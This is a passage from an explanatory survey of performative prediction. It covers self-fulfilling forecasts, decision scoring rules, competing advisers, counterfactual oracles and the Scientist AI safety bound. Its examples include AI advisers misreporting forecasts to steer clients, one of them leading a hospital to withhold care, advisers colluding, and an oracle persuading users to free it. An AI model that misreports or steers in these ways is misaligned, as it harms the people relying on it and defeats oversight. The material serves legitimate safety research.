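A similar argument applies when traders influence the event through the price. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, in a model of a prediction market, that the market's forecast is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in it. The linear example from the bank-run case, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, illustrates why. A single forecaster paid by the quadratic rule announces 100%, although the only correct forecast is 60%. Suppose instead that the public forecast is the average of reports from 100 traders, each paid by the same rule. A trader who raises their report by one percentage point now raises the true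 probability by only 0.005 points, but still bears the full penalty for being wrong. Each trader therefore reports about 60.1%, and the true probability is almost the same.

This result doesn't determine which fixed point a market reaches if there are several, so a market on the original bank run could still settle on either calm or panic. It also covers only traders' influence through their forecasts. A trader with a tiny share of the market may strongly influence the event by other means, as the engineer could by delaying her company's product. In the Bitcoin market, about one account in 300 was enough to change many results.

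Earlier studies found that attempts to distort a market's price usually failed, because other traders profited by correcting it. But traders can't correct an outcome in the same way. If someone delays a product's release, the contract pays those who bet on the delay, and traders who bet on a timely release lose.

Small groups who decide an outcome together can also cooperate. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) drew on an experiment in which students bet on the ratings that students would give their instructors. In a simplified version, Alice and Bob each rate an instructor 0 or 1 and bet on the average. The market pays each of them for reducing the squared distance between the price and that average. If Alice moves the price from 0.50 to 0.75, Bob moves it to 1, and both then give a rating of 1, Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.0625, whatever they think of the instructor.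 The final price matches the average rating exactly but contains no information about the teaching.

Chakraborty and Das show that this happens when Bob is likely to trade. If he is unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict his honest rating, and the price becomes informative again. They expect the incentive to manipulate to be weak when each person has only a small effect on the outcome.

A commenter raised the same concern about AI forecasters that compete with one another, asking in a discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* whether such a system might bribe the leading presidential candidate to drop out and then bet on the other candidate. The reply was that a system able to act on the world could do this, but that a predictive model's only action, by default, is to make predictions.

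## An adviser forecasts the result of each option

An AI that can only make predictions affects events through what people do after reading its predictions. Its client could therefore ask for conditional forecasts, one for each action the client might take. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this when it forecasts temperatures under several emissions scenarios. Conditional forecasts can be correct where no single forecast would be, but they also give the forecaster a new way to steer events, by misleading the client about which action is best.

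### Correct forecasts for each action

In the Covid example, policy makers order social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and any forecast that gives only one probability turns out wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that the forecaster can avoid this by making two forecasts, that infections will certainly spread without distancing and that they certainly won't spread with it. The policy makers compare the two and order distancing, and infections stay low. The forecast for no distancing would also have been correct if they had done nothing.

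*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a less extreme example, in which the chance of a large outbreak is 80% without intervention and 25% with it. With the same 50% threshold, no single forecast is correct, but the pair "80% without, 25% with" is correct whatever the policy makers decide.

This works only if the action carries all of the forecast's influence on the outcome. In symbols, for forecast F, action A and outcome Y,

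P(Y | A, F) = P(Y | A).

The condition fails if people who read the 80% forecast stay at home without an order, because the chance of an outbreak without intervention then depends on the announcement. It can also fail if officials have information of their own, such as early reports of a more infectious variant. If they order distancing after a mild forecast, they have probably heard something alarming, but after a severe forecast they might give the same order without any such information.

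Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary if the client knows only which things influence which. If the forecast might affect the outcome other than through the action, there is always a possible response under which no conditional forecast is correct. They also mention a simpler approach: during the pandemic, some forecasters looked only a short way ahead, before new measures could affect the figures.

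The client also has to describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast of how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order. The forecast can still influence their choice of dish. A forecast that they won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap.

### Steering the client's choice

Suppose a company asks an AI adviser how likely a product launch is to succeed under each of two plans. The adviser knows that the true chances are 50% for plan A and 25% for plan B. The company follows the plan with the higher forecast, then scores that forecast with the logarithmic rule. It can't score the other forecast, because nobody finds out how the other plan would have gone.

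| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan followed | True chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.562 |

The adviser scores higher by understating the better plan, because a launch that will probably fail is easier to predict than one with even odds. Its forecast for plan B is correct, so comparing that forecast with what happens would reveal no error. These probabilities come from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, which first formalized the problem.

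The difference can be much larger when there are more possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider a choice between the client's best action, which leads to any of several outcomes with equal probability, and an action that is certain to lead to a bad outcome. With ten equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the other.

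In a medical case Hudson describes, one type of patient has a 90% chance of dying in intensive care, or 20% with extra care. The hospital gives extra care only to patients whose predicted risk is above 70%. If the AI makes a single prediction, it gets the highest expected score by predicting exactly 70%, so the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die.

Asking for two predictions doesn't help these patients. An honest AI would predict a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The hospital would then provide the care, and the AI's expected logarithmic score would be −0.50. If the AI falsely predicted a risk above 90% with extra care, the hospital would withhold the care, and the AI's expected score would rise to −0.33 because only its correct prediction of 90% would be scored.

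### What a scoring rule cannot do

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem if the client always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it gives the same score for correctly forecasting a 90% chance of success as for correctly forecasting a 90% chance of failure. A client might prefer such a rule because they don't have to put a value on every possible outcome. But the score then can't reward the adviser for leading the client to a good outcome.

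If the client chooses in other ways, the adviser may even gain by misreporting the forecast for the action the client takes. Suppose the company follows plan A unless the forecast for plan B is at least 40%. An honest adviser reports 25% for plan B, so the company follows plan A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the adviser reports 40% instead, the company switches to plan B and the expected squared error falls to 0.21. About 0.19 of this comes from plan B's unpredictability and 0.02 from the false forecast.

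Boeken and colleagues prove that this can happen with any ordinary scoring rule under which some events are easier to forecast than others. For each such rule, they construct a way of choosing actions that lets the adviser score better by telling the lie, even if every action always has some chance of being chosen.

### Decision markets

The same problem affects markets. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which a client opens a prediction market for each action, takes the action whose market has the best price, and cancels all trades in the other markets.

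*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. A trader agrees with the figure for B but believes A's chance is 70%. If she corrects A's price, the manager still hires B and cancels her trade, so she earns nothing.

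If she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and the project's chance of finishing on time falls from 80% to 70%. Under the quadratic rule, she then expects to gain 0.02 for correcting A's price and loses nothing for her false forecast about B. A later trader could profit by correcting B's price, so the trick works best just before the markets close.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the client choose at random, with every action getting some chance. The client can still strongly favor the action that looks best. The adviser's score is

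s(pₐ, y) / dₐ,

where s is any strictly proper scoring rule, pₐ is the forecast for the chosen action a, y is the outcome and dₐ is the probability with which the client chose a. An unlikely choice therefore counts for more when it happens. In the expected score, each action's probability multiplies a term that is divided by the same probability, so the two cancel. What remains is the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, which the adviser can't raise by influencing the choice.

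Suppose the company follows the plan with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. An honest adviser has an expected logarithmic score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. If the adviser reports 20% for plan A, the company usually follows plan B, but the expected score falls to −1.479.

This method gives honest forecasts for every action, including those the client rarely takes. But the company sometimes knowingly follows the worse plan, which lowers its overall chance of success from 50% to 47.5%.

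Chen and colleagues prove that a strict incentive for full honesty is possible only if every action has some chance of being taken. Their proof compares two forecasters who agree about everything except an action the client will never take. No outcome can reveal which of them is right, so no payment can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

Making bad actions very unlikely reduces the harm but increases the possible payments. Suppose each market starts at 50% and uses the quadratic rule, with one point worth $1,000. The company would normally owe at most $500, but if it follows a plan that had a 1% chance of being chosen, it could owe $50,000. To be sure of never owing more than that, it must give each plan at least a 1% chance. With ten plans, it could follow the best one up to 91% of the time.

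The adviser must also believe the client's promise to choose partly at random. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who promises to sometimes hire the slower developer is not credible. A health minister who promised to choose the response to an epidemic by a weighted coin toss would be even less credible. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training an AI this way would take enormous amounts of data if some actions were very rare.

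*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having experts forecast an observable proxy for each action's consequences. Their scores then don't depend on the client's decision, so the client can simply take the best action. A company choosing between two products might sell both in a small test market and score the forecasts on those sales. The method requires a proxy that the client can observe for every action and that reliably indicates the final result.

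### Selling the adviser shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to give the adviser a stake in the client's success. For example, a consultant who owns shares in a project lowers their value by recommending the worse plan.

The client can also learn how well the adviser expects the project to go by offering shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the launch succeeds, and the price starts at zero and rises by one cent for every ten shares the adviser buys. With plan A, a share is worth 50 cents on average, so the adviser buys until the price reaches 50 cents, at 500 shares. These cost $125 and are worth $250 on average, for an expected profit of $125. With plan B, the adviser would buy 250 shares and expect a profit of about $31. The adviser therefore recommends plan A, and the client can tell from the number of shares bought that the adviser gives it a 50% chance of success.

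The client can't use the same method to learn everything about the plan. Suppose a payment rule never rewards bad recommendations. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the only fact about the recommended action's outcome that such a rule can strictly reward the adviser for reporting is its expected utility, or average value, to the client. For example, one plan might earn $1 million for certain, while another has equal chances of earning nothing and $2 million. The adviser has no reason to tell the client which kind it is recommending. Paying extra for that information would again favor predictable plans.

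A client with several advisers must also stop them from selling shares they don't own, because such sales would let them profit if the project failed. The engineer who bet that her company's product would be late had this kind of incentive.

Hudson's main objection is that the client has to define its utility in advance, which is hard for anything more complicated than profit. If the client instead reports afterwards how good the outcome was, the adviser can gain by influencing that report or by changing what the client values. A chatbot rewarded through a wellbeing survey has the same incentive.

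### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues combine the client's utility with an ordinary score. If the client takes action a and the outcome is y, the adviser receives

U(a, y) + Δ × s(pₐ, y),

where U is the client's utility and s is a strictly proper score, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The client sets Δ below the smallest difference in expected utility between any two actions. The reward for accuracy is then too small to make a worse action attractive, but it still makes an honest forecast for the best action score higher than a false one.

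In the company example, let U be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The plans differ by 0.25, so the company could set Δ to 0.2. If s is 1 minus the squared error, an honest forecast for plan A earns the adviser 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. Steering the company to plan B earns at most 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125, or about 0.41. If Δ were 5, the adviser would prefer plan B, which would earn about 4.31, compared with 4.25 for plan A.

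The client therefore needs to know both its utility and the smallest gap between actions before it hears the forecasts. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this is reasonable for a choice like whether to attempt a risky operation, where the results are likely to differ a lot. If two actions might be almost equally good, Δ has to be tiny, and the adviser gets almost nothing for an accurate forecast.

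### Charging only for errors

The other solution from Boeken and colleagues doesn't require the client to state its utility. It extends the method that penalized the bank-run forecaster only for its estimated squared error. The client estimates this error separately for each action it takes, so it needs at least two outcomes for each of those actions.

The adviser no longer gains by leading the company to the more predictable plan, but it doesn't lose anything by doing so either. The company follows plan A if the adviser reports 50% and 25%, and plan B if it reports 20% and 25%, and the expected charge is zero in both cases. Honesty about both plans becomes strictly better only if the company sometimes follows each of them.

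Trying every action also helps when a developer retrains a model. In the earlier hospital example, a model that predicts a single risk can settle on 70% and cause the hospital to withhold a helpful treatment forever. Boeken and colleagues prove that a model with a separate prediction for each action can become correct after one retraining, and that further retraining leaves it unchanged. The proof assumes that there is enough data, that the model is flexible enough to fit it, that every type of patient has some chance of receiving each action, and that doctors don't choose treatments using patient information the model lacks.

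### Two advisers in competition

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more advisers for forecasts and score them against one another. Let pᵢ be adviser i's forecast for the action the client takes. With n advisers, adviser i's score is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, y) − [1/(n − 1)] × Σ s(pⱼ, y),

where s is a symmetric, strictly proper rule and the sum runs over all the other advisers. With two advisers, each simply receives its own score minus the other's. The scores add up to zero, so one adviser can gain only if another loses. If the client takes an action with a more predictable outcome, both advisers find it easier to forecast, and the benefit cancels out.

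The client also needs a rule for choosing when the advisers disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the client is "optimistic", meaning it judges each action by the most favorable forecast any adviser gives it. The table shows what happens in the company example under the logarithmic scoring rule.

| Adviser 1's forecasts for A and B | Adviser 2's forecasts for A and B | Plan followed | Adviser 1's expected score | Adviser 2's expected score |
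|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | B | −0.25 | 0.25 |

If both advisers understate plan A, either can gain 0.22 by telling the truth. The optimistic company then follows plan A, and the other adviser's forecast for it turns out poor. If both overstate plan B, either can gain 0.25 by giving the correct figure. The company still follows plan B because of the other adviser's inflated forecast, which turns out to be wrong.

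Hudson's proof generalizes these two cases. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no adviser can gain by changing its own. In any equilibrium, every adviser's expected score is zero. With two advisers, this is because either can guarantee zero by copying the other. But if the advisers mislead the client about the best action or make another action look better, one of them can earn more than zero by correcting the error. So in every equilibrium, the client takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. The client doesn't have to choose at random or say how much it values each outcome.

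A real client might not want to ignore the less favorable forecasts. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two advisers, as long as the client's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Averaging can fail with three or more advisers, because one honest adviser may not outweigh several who understate how good the best action's result would be.

Hudson also shows how a client can choose among many options. The client can split them into two groups, ask for forecasts of what would happen if it continued the search within each group, and keep the better group. Repeating this finds the best of 1,000 options in about ten steps. So the client can describe its actions in great detail, which leaves the forecasts less room to influence anything else.

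### Forecasts for the actions not taken

Hudson's main theorem guarantees honesty only about the action the client takes. The advisers have no direct reason to be accurate about other actions, although a very bad forecast can be risky. Suppose adviser 1 says that plan B has no chance of success. Under the logarithmic rule, adviser 2 can report 51% for plan B so that the client follows it. Adviser 1 then faces an infinite penalty if plan B succeeds, while adviser 2 loses only a little by exaggerating. Under the quadratic rule, this attack would narrowly fail, because 51% is slightly further from the truth than 0%.

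A client that wants honest forecasts for every action could pick an action on which the advisers disagree whenever there is one. Hudson proves that this works when all the advisers know the true probabilities. But even tiny errors would make the advisers disagree about every action, and the client would then choose actions without regard to how good they were.

A more practical approach is for the client to choose at random among the actions that the client finds acceptable. Under some conditions on how the client does this, the advisers have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those actions. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this approach never requires the client to risk a disastrous action.

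### Competition in training

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network with random settings determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated client with random preferences chose among the actions, favoring those with better forecasts. To create a strong incentive to steer the client, Hudson's training method accounted for how changing the forecasts would change the client's choice.

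He compared ordinary training with two forms of competition. In one, the model competed against an exact copy of itself. In the other, it competed against a slightly different version, which he produced by randomly switching off parts of the network.

With ordinary training, the model became the most accurate of all on the actions the client chose. But its average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. Hudson attributes this to a feedback loop in which the worse the model's forecast for an action became, the more the model gained by steering the client away from it. With either form of competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the client's results kept improving.

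In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the client. Competition against an exact copy reduced steering about as well as training that ignored the forecasts' influence on the client. This makes sense because a model and its copy always have the same score, so neither can gain by changing which action the client chooses. Competition between two slightly different versions reduced steering faster and further, and gave the client better results. Hudson suggests this was because the client tried a wider range of actions.

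The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the client's way of choosing and the number of competitors. But he tested only small models in an invented world, and he says tests in more complex environments, especially with real data, are still needed.

### When competition fails

Hudson's theorems assume that all advisers know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, an adviser can again have an incentive to steer the decision. Suppose the company averages two advisers' forecasts. Adviser 2 knows nothing and reports 50% for both plans. If adviser 1 is honest, the company follows plan A and both advisers score zero. If adviser 1 instead reports 20% for plan A, the averages are 35% for plan A and 37.5% for plan B. The company follows plan B, and adviser 1 expects to gain 0.13 because it can forecast that plan better than its rival.

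Two copies of the same model have the same information, but they also share their mistakes. If both copies' best estimate of plan A's chance of success is 20%, and that estimate is wrong, the company follows plan B and never discovers the error. Neither copy can gain by correcting the other, because both make the same error.

The advisers might also collude. In the second row of the table, both understate plan A and both score zero, the same as if they had been honest. Agreeing on this lie doesn't raise their scores, or lower them as long as both keep to it, but they might have another reason to want plan B. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that earlier work on such forecasts assumed experts had no direct interest in the client's decision. An adviser's supplier or owner could easily have one.

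The gain of 0.22 would give two independent advisers an incentive to break the agreement. Two copies of one model may not have that incentive if each expects the other to reason the same way. Each would then expect that if it told the truth, its copy would too, and both would still score zero.

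## A predictor built to have no stake in events

Scoring advisers against one another works only if they don't collude, and many of the other remedies for steering require the client to choose partly at random or to put a value on every outcome. Some researchers have instead tried to train a predictor so that its effect on events never changes its reward. People would still act on its predictions and change events as a result, but the predictor would gain nothing from those changes.

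### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that the oracle is far more intelligent than its users, and that at least one possible answer would persuade them to release it from confinement, which would earn it the highest possible reward. The paper's "counterfactual oracle" has no reason to give that answer, because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote.

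Suppose the newspaper in the bank-run example asks a counterfactual oracle for the chance of a run, and the oracle records a number. A random device then hides the number from everyone with a probability of perhaps 1%. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.

If there is no erasure, the operator switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then does the newspaper read the forecast and publish it. If there is an erasure, the newspaper publishes nothing. An automated system waits to see whether the bank has a run, then pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. The reward is

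R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer and S is the scoring rule. An answer that nobody has read can't affect F, so McCarthy's assumption holds again. The best answer is the true chance of a run when the newspaper publishes no forecast.

If that chance is 30%, an oracle that answers 30% has an expected quadratic score of 0.58 in an erased episode. An oracle that answers 100% has an expected score of −0.40, although 100% was the best forecast when the newspaper published and scored every forecast.

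Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company earned between 0 and 25 if nobody read the prediction, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction if people did. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased before anyone read it, and its error in those episodes fell to zero.

The network's error stayed well above zero when people read its predictions. For example, a company that would have earned 6 if nobody read the forecast gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 7.8 once people read it. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, but nothing in the network's training pushed it toward that forecast. Across all 26 companies, predictions that would be perfect if nobody read them have a mean squared error of about 19 once people do.

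### What erasures cost

The oracle learns only from episodes in which its answer is erased. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, a developer would have to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and whoever asked those 1,000 questions would get no answer.

They also can't simply ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle could predict this, its best answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. This would bring back the influence the design was meant to remove.

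The automated system also needs an outcome to measure. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, the oracle has an incentive to answer accurately only if the hospital tries the treatment when the answer is erased before anyone there sees it. The scoring system must also be safe from manipulation.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model. No real answers are lost, but the quality of each answer depends on how well that model represents a world without that answer.

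Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. People read every answer, so a forecast on the list can still be self-fulfilling. The researchers warn against questions where the oracle could make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. Splitting a long answer between two oracles is also risky if the operators can't check each part separately, because two harmless messages might combine into a dangerous one.

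### The reader has seen the answer

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, but the person asking already knows that they will. If the outcome depends on what they believe after reading the answer, the answer is about the wrong situation. In the bank example, the correct forecast for a world without the forecast is a 30% chance of a run. When the newspaper publishes that figure, the chance drops to about 25%.

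The objection still applies when the question is about a danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove wrong once somebody acts on them. But the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is not the same as what would happen if nobody did anything, because people might act without reading it.

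Suppose a city asks an oracle how many people a flood will kill. Without the oracle's answer, officials would watch the river and evacuate in time, and ten people would die. The oracle therefore answers ten. If the officials conclude that the flood will be minor, they may cancel the evacuation, and many more people will die. The city would then have been safer without the oracle's answer, even though the oracle gained nothing from the result.

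### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or to check the plans of other AI systems by estimating how likely each is to cause harm.

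In the proposal, the system adjusts its parameters to explain a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens when people use the system affects its training. It also has no memory from one question to the next.

To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users could ask what would happen if the system's answer had no effect. A counterfactual oracle is asked the same question, but some of its answers are actually erased. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues noticed that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, its probability is zero, and any probability conditional on it becomes zero divided by zero. No answer would then be favored over another in training, so the system could choose one for its effects.

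*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a mathematical argument. Its predictor can estimate what will happen once people have received the predictor's answer, so the argument no longer depends on imagining that the answer has no effect. This avoids Heitzig's objection.

The first step is to prepare the data so that most text is recorded as a claim somebody made, with its source and date. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are recorded as facts. The predictor has to treat the truth of each claim as one possible reason somebody made it. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the people in its data, some of whom lie or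 pursue goals of their own.

Training then aims at a single correct answer to each question:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here P₀ is the prior, a broad set of starting probabilities that favors simpler explanations, and Dₙ is the dataset of n observations. Pₙ, the posterior, is the probability of y given x and the data. The training loss is zero only if the predictor gives this probability for every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because the prior, the data and the range of theories under consideration determine its answers, though those answers can still be wrong.

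### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the process may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what happens, or what somebody expects to happen, when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on later events. It also rules out choosing the saved version that proves most accurate after release. That kind of outer-loop selection led Krueger and colleagues' learners to influence their own inputs. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers.

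The paper also states the requirement mathematically. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, they can be swapped wherever they appear. A consequence-invariant process would train the predictor with the futures swapped exactly as it trained the original, so the process can't favor either future.

In a simple example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If a predictor announces a chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. Swapping up and down produces a mirror image of the same world, so if a predictor with this kind of symmetry announces a 75% chance of a rise when the number is at 3, it must announce a 25% chance when the number is at −3. It therefore can't push the number towards 5 from both 3 and −3. But it could push the number towards zero from both sides, because zero is its own mirror image.

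Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this symmetry, since a predictor with random initial parameters almost certainly won't have it. They say the requirement is strong and hard to test from outside, and they leave open exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

### Choosing which answer to release

The predictor treats each released answer as an intervention, meaning an event that somebody caused from outside. Otherwise, it could confuse causes with evidence. If a newspaper announces a 90% chance of a bank run, a reader might infer that the bank was already in trouble. A predictor that treats the announcement as an intervention infers nothing from it about the bank's past and changes only what it expects to happen next.

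A separate program decides what to release. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. This is the fixed-point condition again, now applied to the predictor's estimate of the response function. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy it.

The predictor doesn't choose between them. The outer program does, using criteria that its designers have written down and that others can audit. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. The program also has a guardrail, which withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of a chosen harmful event too far above their level with no answer. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the harmful event is a bank run, the figures are as follows:

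| Answer released | Chance of a run | Log-odds | Change from releasing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 | – |
| 10% | 10% | −2.20 | −1.35 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | +1.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 2.20 | +3.04 |

With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would block forecasts of 60% and 90%, and the newspaper would publish 10%. That forecast would be correct and would make the bank safer. Whoever wrote the criteria would also have deliberately chosen to influence depositors.

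If no forecast satisfies the condition, the program can release one that comes close. In the Covid example, where policy makers order social distancing only if the forecast is above 50%, the closest forecast is 50%, which is wrong by 50 percentage points and leads to an outbreak. A forecast of 51% is almost as close and prevents the outbreak, so choosing a forecast by accuracy alone would lead to the worse outcome.

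### The safety bound

The guardrail depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimated harm could get dangerous answers past it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They group predictors into bands with similar training losses, and prove that at every step of training

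probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, when the parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short because the theorem assumes that training can't increase the share without limit. How reassuring the bound is depends on C and R, which nobody can calculate in practice. The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal toward dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only by accident.

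The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. In the paper's example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. A predictor's errors could easily be related. One that wrongly classified flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and such predictors could be far more common than the calculation implies. They acknowledge in the appendix that the argument weakens if harmful errors coincide with changes to the predictor that barely affect its training loss.

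Researchers could test a claimed value of R by searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would disprove the claim, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

The appendix also gives a simpler result that doesn't involve C or R. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system is safe in the limit if the posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail. That condition has to hold over the whole period of use, because small effects can accumulate. If each answer added 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, 500 answers could raise its probability from 1% to about 60%.

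### What the bound does not cover

The bound covers only harm from a predictor that behaves as though it had goals its designers never gave it. It doesn't cover harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power, or from people misusing accurate answers. Bengio and colleagues also exclude attacks through cleverly written questions, the safety of AI agents built around the predictor, and the effects of several predictors interacting.

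The design measures danger by the posterior's estimates, not by what would actually happen, so a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can still miss a hazard if the dataset contains no evidence of it. Someone could also use an honest predictor for harm by rigging the prior or the data. The predictor might also contain knowledge that it can't express in language, a problem the design only partly addresses.

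Much of the engineering remains to be done. For example, the paper specifies what data preparation must achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it.

### Training again on new outcomes

A predictor trained on a fixed dataset soon becomes outdated. Bengio and colleagues' proposal allows developers to add later events to the dataset, including the effects of the predictor's own answers, and train a new predictor on it. The new predictor then learns from a world that the old one helped to shape, as the hospital's risk model did.

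The hospital's model could not separate its own effect from the patients' illness. A Scientist AI might do better, because its data could include each released answer alongside what followed. The researchers also suggest adding small artificial cases of performative prediction to the training data. But the predictor would still have little evidence about the effects of answers that nobody had released. If the outer program announced a 10% forecast for each of 100 similar banks, the next dataset would contain 100 examples of what follows a 10% forecast and none of what follows a 90% forecast.

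Retraining doesn't reward the old predictor for its influence, because that predictor's training ended before the outcomes arrived. The next training run favors whichever predictor best explains the enlarged dataset. If the old predictor had made bank runs easier to forecast, its successor would score better, but no training signal would have reinforced that influence in the old predictor.

The incentive could return through the developer's decisions. Suppose a developer trains a new predictor every month, tries different designs, and after a year keeps the design whose forecasts came true most often. This process would favor designs that made events more predictable. To prevent this, the developer would have to apply the ban on using deployment results to the choice between designs as well as to each training run. That would mean ignoring the predictors' real-world track records, which customers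 would probably consider the best evidence of quality.

The predictor can also influence which data people collect. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal describes a research cycle in which the Scientist AI suggests informative experiments, people carry them out and the results join the dataset. They would also use the AI as a guardrail against dangerous experiments. The 2026 safety argument assumes that nobody selected the data to produce a particular effect. This assumption becomes harder to check as more of the data comes from events that earlier predictors influenced.

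### Reporting the smallest consistent set

Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities, which would replace the step in which the outer program picks one self-fulfilling answer. In his example of the startup founder, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be self-fulfilling.

More than one set can meet the requirement that the true probability lies in the set once people have read it. The set containing only 10% meets it, and so does the set containing only 90%. Neither is smaller than the other, so somebody would still have to choose. The range from 0% to 100% also meets the requirement, but the founder would learn nothing from it.

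Heitzig therefore requires the set to stay correct however readers narrow it down. If f(C) is the probability that results when people act on the set C, then C must equal

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

which is the collection of probabilities that all its parts would produce. The parts include the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. Enlarging C can only enlarge F(C), and a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that there is then a smallest set with C = F(C). Heitzig calls it the least fixed point.

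One can find the set by starting with nothing and adding each number that must be in it. Heitzig supposes that the founder's chance is 40% without an answer, so 40% goes in. Announcing 40% would reduce the chance to about 31%, so that goes in too. Readers could now adopt either number or both. Announcing 31% would lead to about 23%, and announcing both numbers would lead to about 27%, so 23% and 27% also go in.

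In this example, uncertainty also unsettles the founder and pulls her chance back towards 40%. The set ends up containing every value from 10% to about 26% and scattered values up to 40%. It never includes 80% or 90%, because repeated announcements starting from 40% lead down towards 10%.

A set with gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers unbroken ranges, like the 10% to 30% in the bank example. If uncertainty itself stopped affecting the founder, her range would be 10% to 40%.

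The width of the range can depend heavily on the founder's chance of success if the AI gives no answer. At 81%, the AI would report 81% to 90%, but at 79% it would report 10% to 79%, because 80% is a tipping point between success and failure. An error of two percentage points in estimating this chance could therefore turn a precise, encouraging answer into a vague one.

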